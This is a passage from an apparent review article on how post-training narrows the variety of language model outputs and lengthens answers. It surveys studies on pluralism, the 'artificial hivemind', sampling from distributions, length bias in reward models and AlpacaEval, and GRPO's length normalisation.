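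This guarantee is most useful for short answers. Collision probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the limit rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 1, and small errors on each token can easily add up to that over a long answer. The guarantee also applies to whatever data the developer chooses, so if the examples come from two models that answer in much the same way, successful SFT will reproduce that sameness.

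### How much of this is due to RLHF?

Kirk and colleagues provide good evidence that RLHF can make a model's output less varied. Their summarising model lost variety when they applied RLHF after SFT on human writing. The Olmo 3 results can't contradict this, because none of Olmo 3's training stages is RLHF in the strict sense. DPO used preference pairs that were synthetic or judged by GPT models, and the final stage rewarded answers that a program could check.

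The Olmo 3 results show that a model can lose variety without any RLHF of its own. The Think model lost 62% of its base model's variety before any preference tuning. The RLVR experiments show that rewarding correct answers can also reduce variety, even when no rater's preferences are involved.

Human preferences may still be partly responsible for the variety lost in SFT, because the models that wrote the training data included DeepSeek-R1 and several GPT models, which had been through post-training of their own. Measuring variety at each stage shows where a model lost it, but not whether the habits behind the loss came from the models that wrote its training data.

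None of these experiments directly tests whether the teacher's preference tuning causes the loss of variety. A direct test would train three copies of one base model by SFT on the same prompts. The first copy would learn from human answers, the second from an assistant's answers before its preference tuning, and the third from the same assistant's answers afterwards. If only the third copy became narrow, the teacher's preference tuning would be the cause.

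Fixing one stage may also not be enough. Think and Instruct lost their variety at different points but finished with similar amounts, 38% and 34% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues infer that broader SFT data delays the loss without changing how much variety remains at the end. Two related lines from one model family are weak evidence for a general rule, but in Instruct, DPO and RLVR removed more variety than the second round of SFT had restored.

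## Whether anything of value is lost

Output can become narrower without becoming worse. Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the variety Olmo 3 lost on one set of programming problems consisted of broken programs. For open-ended questions, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that turning a base model into an assistant mostly removes unhelpful answers and gathers the useful content of the others into one longer reply. If they are right, someone who asks once may learn more from the assistant than from the base model, although asking again would add little.

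### Two kinds of pluralism

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some reference group of people would. They call a response Overton pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer to the question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

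Suppose 70% of a country's people want to ban cars from city centres and 30% don't. A model with distributional pluralism would argue for the ban in about 70 of 100 conversations and against it in the other 30. A model with Overton pluralism would set out both positions in all 100. The second model's answers could be nearly identical, so it would count as collapsed on the usual measures of variety, even though each of its readers would see both sides.

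Sorensen and colleagues recommend different kinds of pluralism for different uses. Overton pluralism, which presents several views in one answer, suits advice, where the reader should weigh them. It needs long answers, and it can create a false balance by giving a weak position as much room as a strong one. Distributional pluralism, which matches the spread of answers in a population, suits simulations such as a trial run of a survey. It is harder to apply to a general assistant because nobody has settled which population the assistant should match. Sorensen and colleagues also define steerable pluralism, the ability to answer from a particular perspective on request.

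### Several views in one answer

Lake and colleagues used one set of 434 short controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and another of 50 broader requests for opinions or advice, such as who the greatest woman in history was. They sampled five answers to each question from Llama 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and five from its assistant version, Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both of two answers divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over pairs of answers to the same question.

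| Questions | Model | Helpfulness | Overlap | Length relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Controversial | Assistant | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |
| Broader | Base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Broader | Assistant | 4.94 | 0.34 | 3.7 |

The assistant's answers were longer and more helpful than the base model's, but also more alike. To see what was lost, Lake and colleagues compared each base-model answer with the assistant's answer to the same question. GPT-4 judged how much of the base-model answer's content the assistant had covered and, separately, how helpful the base-model answer was. Base-model answers that contained something new were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly made points that the assistant had also made.

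On the controversial questions, pluralism shifted from different positions across samples to multiple views within a single answer. The base model usually answered yes or no, and its position varied between samples, while the assistant usually and consistently presented both sides.

One objection is that a base model whose answers are this poor has few good ones to lose. Lake and colleagues partly meet it by repeating the comparison with a prompt that showed the base model three example conversations. The examples raised the base model's helpfulness on the controversial questions to 4.00, and the assistant's answers covered even more of the content. A more serious weakness is that GPT-4 was the judge and may have favoured the assistant's answers for their length.

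A model's answers can be similar without being long or thorough. On the controversial questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and were rated lower for depth (3.08 against 4.48), but they overlapped more, at 0.45.

### What a longer answer can't contain

The argument works best for questions whose answers can be combined, such as one about cars in city centres, where a single reply can include five opinions. It works less well for short stories, because one story can't include five different ones. Lake and colleagues don't cover fiction. They excluded requests for coding, rewriting and summaries, as well as subjective questions about identity, and they tested only English questions on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The argument also doesn't apply to simulated survey respondents, because a respondent who gives every reasonable answer is no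 use to a pollster.

An answer can present both sides of a yes-or-no question and still omit views that many people hold. *POW* (2025) used indirect tasks to test which political views language models would express. Most models seemed unable or unwilling to articulate the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Some of these gaps may be deliberate, if developers consider the positions too extreme.

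Correct answers can also leave out things a reader would have wanted. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but in ten attempts the models in their example gave only Euclid's. When asked for texts about famous members of various professions, all ten models together named only 2% to 24% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia lists.

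A student who sees only Euclid's proof may miss techniques that would help with other problems. The Wikipedia lists are a demanding standard, though. Most people asked to name a famous physicist would probably also pick from a handful of names, so low coverage of the lists doesn't show that models are narrower than people, or that training narrowed them.

### The artificial hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition in answers to more ordinary requests. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They then used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

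Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey". DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case. Similarity between companies limits what a user can gain by switching assistants. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but didn't test either.

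The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of the answers from all 25 models showed a large cluster comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Repetition would matter less if the answers it displaces were worse. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and the raters often disagreed. Reward models also matched the average human rating less well among answers with similar ratings. This could mean that reward models score one of several equally good answers above the others, and training would then amplify that preference. But the correlation tends to fall whenever a comparison is limited to answers with similar ratings, so the drop alone is weak evidence of a fault in reward models.

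### A stricter comparison

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute Jiang and colleagues' main example and interpretation of the similarity scores. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and obtained 2,150 answers by 43 models from Jiang and colleagues. They then used a language model to label what each answer compared time to.

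In the new data, 80.5% of answers used a river metaphor, and other comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a fire and a glacier. In the original data, 90.2% used a river metaphor and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers therefore didn't form two groups. An answer could contain several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which makes it a favourable example for the hivemind claim.

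This corrects the description of the repetition more than it weakens the evidence for it. One metaphor that appears in 90% of answers is arguably a more extreme collapse than two competing ones. Of the new answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but point out that the rarer metaphors still matter for remedies because the models already produce them without special prompting.

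Schaeffer and colleagues' second criticism is that *Artificial Hivemind* judged similarity against too low a baseline. It used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers about time will score higher than that even if they have nothing else in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas both by having a language model label them and by grouping the embeddings.

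| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of pairs for the same request scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is still two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious about both points. It describes "two visually prominent regions" in the plot and says that the comparison with unrelated requests isn't a matched baseline.

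The remaining gap shows that models repeat themselves, but not that they do so more than people would. Any collection in which some answers repeat an idea would score higher than pairs chosen for having different ideas. A thousand human writers might also often compare time to a river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave that question open because nobody has collected human answers to the same requests. They tried a small pilot but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. It is also hard to judge how similar the models are without a comparable figure for 25 independent writers. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. That number would be one if the models were completely separate, and about 22 if answers carried no trace of their source.

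### Narrow defaults and lost abilities

A model that usually writes about Einstein may still be able to write about other physicists, so a narrow default doesn't prove that an ability is lost. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which appears under ordinary prompts, from latent diversity, which a user can recover by repeatedly asking for something new. In ten ordinary attempts, the models they tested averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Every model produced more when the prompts explicitly asked for alternatives.

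In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can also damage the ability. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable choices that reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained a separate copy of a model towards each value. They used SFT on three models and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

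The models then answered new questions, first without guidance and then with an explicit instruction to follow one side's values. A model passed the second test on a question only if it could follow each side when asked. Early in the SFT run, the models were already choosing the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed. This happened with all three training methods, and a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse in both DPO and RLHF.

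Dierking and colleagues asked the models which choice matched a description of each side's values, without asking them to adopt those values. Performance on this recognition test fell along with the ability to follow instructions, which suggests that outright refusal was a minor cause of the decline. The researchers then briefly trained the final Llama-3.1 models on correctly answered recognition questions. Recognition and instruction-following both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults.

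The quick recovery suggests that training had blocked the ability rather than erased it. The scores support this too, because a model that guessed would choose correctly for both sides about a quarter of the time. A score near zero therefore suggests a strong habit of choosing the trained answer whatever the question. Some models that failed the multiple-choice test could still argue for the other side in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too. The distinction makes little difference to users who can't retrain the model, because an instruction that used to work no longer does.

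Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training data, whereas commercial models are trained on many goals at once. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) gives some evidence from released models, reporting that instruction-tuned models struggle to adapt their answers to what the prompt specifies and that base models are a very strong baseline at this. In all ten comparisons of Gemma and Qwen models, the instruction-tuned version was also less well calibrated than the base model.

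### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A population simulation needs a model to give different answers in the right proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with simple targets. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked for one answer in each of 200 separate requests. It answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so it was using the instruction, but only to choose the more likely option.

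They measured the error by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here p_i is the target share of answer i, and q_i is the share the model produced. The result is the proportion of answers that would have to change to match the target. For GPT-4o's run of 200 As, it is 0.30. Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time gave average errors of 0.43 to 0.52 across five targets. When the prompt asked for the whole distribution at once, as probabilities or as a list of examples, the error fell to 0.03.

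Raising the temperature can't repair this. On some targets, the scores of the two most likely tokens differed by more than 14 on the natural-logarithm scale, which means odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, a difference of 14 still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

The prompt in these tests had already stated the percentages, which makes the contrast between describing and sampling less surprising. Opinion surveys are a harder test of the model's knowledge. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew surveys of Americans and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an average error of 0.46. Asking once for the whole population's distribution, without personas, gave an error of 0.22.

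In a smaller test, each pairing of persona and question was run 50 times, and for 57% of the pairs the answer never changed. A persona with six attributes stands for many people who disagree, so its answers should vary more than one person's would. Matching the personas to the people who had taken the survey didn't help, so the error doesn't seem to come from a poor choice of personas.

In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, average sampling error was higher after instruction tuning, though the base models weren't good at sampling either.

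| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

RLHF isn't necessary for the effect, since Mistral's developers describe their recipe as supervised fine-tuning without it. In OLMo-2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Further training doesn't always raise the error, since a version of Qwen trained much further on ordinary text prediction on code had an error of 0.17, slightly below its base model's. These comparisons used small models because matching base and assistant versions of the largest ones weren't available.

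*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found a similar difference in longer text. When pairs of base and instruction-tuned models continued conversations from Reddit, the base model's replies varied more in both wording and meaning in every pair. A simulation that leaves out most of the variety among real speakers can't be accurate, though variety alone doesn't make the base model's replies accurate.

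### Games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, looked at tasks where predictability is a handicap. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four assistants built from it, three from successive stages of Tülu 3 and one from Meta. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all four assistants strongly favoured 7. The base model also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

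The models then played rock paper scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program. The program could see how likely the model was to make each move, and chose the best reply. These are the results for the versions with 70 billion parameters:

| Player | Rock paper scissors, win rate minus loss rate | Hide-and-seek, rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 86% |
| Base model | −15.0 | 75.5% |
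| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Finished Tülu 3 | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | 31.0% |

Most of the damage to Tülu came from SFT and DPO, and the final stage changed little. These scores exaggerate the practical harm because a real opponent can't see a model's probabilities. An assistant that can run programs could also use one to get a random number. But predictability could still matter in a negotiation, where an opponent who can predict the next offer has an advantage.

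The number experiment also gives some support to the idea that variety moves from between answers to within a single answer. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one reply, every assistant's numbers became much more evenly spread, and the three large Tülu models beat the base model on this measure. They did this partly by avoiding repeats, as people do when trying to look random. In truly random lists of ten, three repeats were the most common result, while the assistants most often produced none.

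Poetry is a better test of whether the lost variety had any artistic value. West and Potts asked the large base model and two of the assistants for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Each model contributed five poems per topic, and people compared them in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant one and wrote the overall favourite on only one topic. Its most original poem about coffee includes the words "neurotransmitters go insane", while a poem by Tülu calls coffee "a soothing friend".

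Originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness had a modest positive one (0.34). Training on this kind of preference would therefore do little to preserve originality in a model's poems, though four topics are too few to establish a general rule. The base model's poems were also the least liked, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, so anyone who used it for its originality would have to read many weak poems to find the good ones.

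## Why answers get longer

Longer replies are sometimes better. Lake and colleagues found that an assistant's long answers held most of the useful points that a base model scattered across several short ones. But assistants also add text that nobody needs, and the cause depends on the training method. In RLHF, the reward model seems to cause most of the increase in length. In RLVR, which doesn't need a learned reward model, part of the increase may come from a division in the training formula. A popular automatic test also gave long answers higher scores, so developers had a reason to tolerate them.

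### Lengths before and after RLHF

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter SFT models, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of replies from a language model that was prompted to write one helpful reply and one unhelpful one. The reply meant to be helpful was automatically labelled as preferred.

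| Dataset | Mean tokens before RLHF | Mean tokens after RLHF | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The last column estimates how much of the improvement in reward did not come from length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after RLHF within each band. If answers in every band score the same as before, and the average rises only because longer answers have become more common, the gain within bands is zero. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands.

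The 2% figure is unreliable because the WebGPT answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length bands contained many answers from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. This gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be high because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

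The method also attributes to length the effect of anything that makes an answer longer. If a model adds a relevant example, the answer moves to a higher length band, and the analysis credits any gain in reward to length instead of the example. The figures show that reward rose mostly along with length, but the extra words were not necessarily padding.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

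$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in answer y, and L is a target length. With WebGPT's target of 156, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64 and an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, whatever their content. Beyond 156 tokens, the score falls.

Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models then compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model. The table gives the win rate against the SFT model, with the mean answer length in tokens in brackets.

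| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. With 500 test prompts per dataset, gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, concludes that length is "most of what RLHF does in the helpfulness setting".

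The other rows of the table don't fit that conclusion well. On WebGPT, the length-only model wrote about half as much as the ordinary RLHF model and did nearly as well. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than the length-only model but had a lower win rate. So the judges weren't simply rewarding length, and training for length must have changed something else about the answers.

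Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. The SFT model would rarely write repetitive filler, so filler incurs a large penalty, and adding description reaches the target with a smaller one. The results without the penalty fit this explanation: the WebGPT and RLCD answers became longer and less popular. But nobody checked the content of the answers directly. The safest conclusion is that training with the learned reward models of 2023 improved these small models little more than training with a crude formula did, at least as measured by simulated judges.

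### Attempts to stop the growth

If the reward model causes the lengthening, changes to later steps should help only partly. Singhal and colleagues tried four: a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, leaving overlong answers out of the updates, and an explicit length penalty. The last of these changed the reward R to

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where N is the maximum desired length and σ is the recent spread of the rewards. An answer of N tokens gets no bonus, and one half as long gets a bonus of σ/2.

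The length penalty worked only on RLCD, where it cut the mean answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred ordinary RLHF's answers 56% of the time. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward. Rescaling the rewards worked better on WebGPT, where it cut the mean from 230 tokens to 128. The judges rated the shorter answers about equally (49% against 51%), so the extra length had apparently not improved the answers. In every run that worked, however, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

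Changing the preference data had larger effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one, whatever the difference in length. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with the preference labels, and how strongly its scores correlated with length among answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation with length | Correlation after balancing |
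|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. Without length, it had apparently learned very little about which answers people preferred, though some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the smaller training set that balancing left. On RLCD, the correlation was almost unchanged, so the bias can't come only from longer answers being preferred more often in the training data.

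The most encouraging result came from Stack, where answers averaged 148 tokens after RLHF with the balanced reward model, compared with 203 before RLHF and 257 after ordinary RLHF. The judges preferred these shorter answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn what makes a technical answer good without relying on length, if the data contain enough other clues.

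Singhal and colleagues lowered the correlation between length and reward with a different change to the data. They added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was preferred to a good answer to another question, which trains the reward model to favor relevant answers. On WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35 and accuracy rose by a point. After RLHF with this reward model, answers averaged 139 tokens on WebGPT and 112 on RLCD, but the RLCD answers were longer than with the ordinary reward model.

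The reward models seem to have learned to favor longer answers from a few easy pairs and then applied that rule to difficult ones, which may explain how a mild imbalance becomes a strong bias. In the training records, their predictions stayed close to even on most pairs and became confident only on a small number of easy ones, where the longer answer had usually won. Their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the longer answer had lost.

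All of these results come from experiments that used 7-billion-parameter models, trained only a small set of added weights, and relied on simulated judges that may themselves favour length. The BiasReducer experiment is newer evidence that training with an uncorrected reward model lengthens answers. But some recent reward models penalise verbosity, so Singhal and colleagues' figures aren't reliable estimates for current assistants.

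### Tests that reward length

Many developers have used AI judges as a cheap way to compare versions of a model. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's average chance of winning.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing a model's instructions could easily change its AlpacaEval score. The baseline model, which scores 50% against itself by definition, scored 64.3% when told to answer with as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise while still giving all the necessary information. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score from 15.7% to 24.4%.

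The test's designers had left length uncorrected because human raters showed a similar preference for longer answers. The preference became a bigger problem once the test was a public leaderboard, since developers could then select models that scored higher because of it. A developer who also uses AI judges to label training data would apply the same preference twice, in training and in choosing which version to release.

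After Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval scores for length, open models that had been through RLHF lost the most places. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, tended to rise. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the test's bias towards long answers. The same pattern could also appear if developers never looked at AlpacaEval but trained on a reward model that favoured length.

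### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

The corrected score answers a hypothetical question: how often would the model win if its answers were as long as the baseline's? Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified notation is

$$P(\text{win on } x) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function is 1/(1+e^{−z}), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, Δℓ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how much length affects this model's chances. The last term allows for some prompts being harder than others. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length matters less. The corrected score is the average of the predicted chances over all the prompts, with the length term set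 to zero.

With φ = 1, a model exactly as good as the baseline wins 68% of the time if its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and 72% if they are always two standard deviations longer. The corrected score is 50% in both cases.

With the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the two instructions. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than Arena's voters did. The corrected score may still have some length bias, because the voters also lean towards longer answers, an assumption behind Arena's style control.

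The length correction created a new way to cheat, because a developer could truncate a model's answers to prompts on which it does badly, and the regression would then attribute those losses to the answers' length. Dubois and colleagues slightly limit the length coefficient, φ, so that the regression attributes a loss to the model's quality first.

Correcting for length is harder when a model always writes more than the baseline, because the data contain no answers of equal length to compare and the corrected score is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this concern about one of its own models, whose answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters during training. It suggests asking such a model for shorter answers, so that the comparison uses real text.

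*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares the corrected scores with human judgements of three sets of GPT-4 answers. People compared these answers both with AlpacaEval's usual baseline and with baseline answers of similar length.

| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate, usual baseline | Length-controlled score | Human win rate, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 11% | 35% | 30% |
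| Detailed | 62% | 54% | 56% |
| Written for higher quality | 67% | 49% | 59% |

The paper measures the correction's error against the first column, which gives a gap of 24 points for concise answers. The last column is a fairer standard because the corrected score is meant to predict the result at equal lengths. Against that column, the gaps are about 6, 2 and 10 points. The correction still seems to go too far, particularly for the answers written for higher quality, where it removes an advantage that people recognised even at similar lengths.

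### Long wrong answers under RLVR

RLVR can also lengthen a model's output, even when the reward depends only on whether a mathematical answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and its responses kept growing as it improved. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason at length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that the training algorithm, GRPO, may have caused some of the growth.

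GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same question. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t}\frac{\pi(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t})}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here n_i is the number of tokens in answer i, π_old is the model before the update, and R_i is the reward. The advantage A_i is positive for answers that score above the group's average and negative for the others. Dividing by n_i causes the problem because it spreads an answer's advantage over all its tokens.

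Suppose two of four answers are right, so the advantages are +1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. The effect is reversed among right answers, where each token of a short answer gets more credit.

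Liu, Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers then stopped getting steadily longer, and the model reasoned about as well as before. Because they removed both divisions, this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. DAPO, another algorithm, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's division. But hard questions tend to produce both long attempts and mistakes, so this gap doesn't prove that the division made wrong answers longer.

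*RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared a model trained only on right answers with one trained on both right and wrong answers. The second gave longer answers, as the theory predicts. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while right ones stayed at 212. That test used only 100 school mathematics problems, and 14 tokens is a small change.

Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect in GRPO is minor because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. It argues that the effect is larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. It also argues that the bias pushes a model towards longer answers when most of its answers are wrong and towards shorter ones when most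 are right.

The formula can't explain all the growth in answer length, since hard problems take more text to work through. But longer reasoning isn't necessarily better. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers included self-checks more often than its base model's did, and that answers with these checks weren't necessarily more accurate.

The division also makes the contrast with RLHF less clear, because the mistake predates GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined several popular open-source PPO programs and found that all of them divided by length, although the published formula doesn't. Some of the lengthening that researchers attributed to human preferences could therefore have come from their software, though this wouldn't explain why balancing the preference data shortened answers on Stack.

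### What the user has to read

Many products hide or collapse the reasoning trace that a model writes before its answer. A long trace takes time and computing power, but the user doesn't have to read it. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* counts the trace and the answer separately. It found that reasoning models use hundreds of tokens to think about questions such as what the capital of Australia is.

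*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures only the visible answer. Its test, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough, each paired with the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", that reply is "Jupiter". A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters in its answer beyond the length of the shortest reply. The YapIndex is the average of the median scores in three categories of prompts.

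They tested 76 models and configurations in January 2026 or shortly before. These are some of the results, in excess characters:

| Model | Vague or empty input | Simple facts | One-line commands | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
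| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, was the most concise of all 76. OpenAI also trained that generation of models with human feedback, so RLHF doesn't inevitably produce long answers to simple questions. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.5 added the most text to one-line commands, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro added the most to vague or empty input. When the prompt was just "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

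Verbosity has not risen steadily. Among 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, weak enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's main models have become more concise since their peak of 253 with GPT-4 Turbo, scoring 167 with GPT-4o, 101 with GPT-5 and 87 with GPT-5.2. Developers can evidently make a model more concise without making it less capable.

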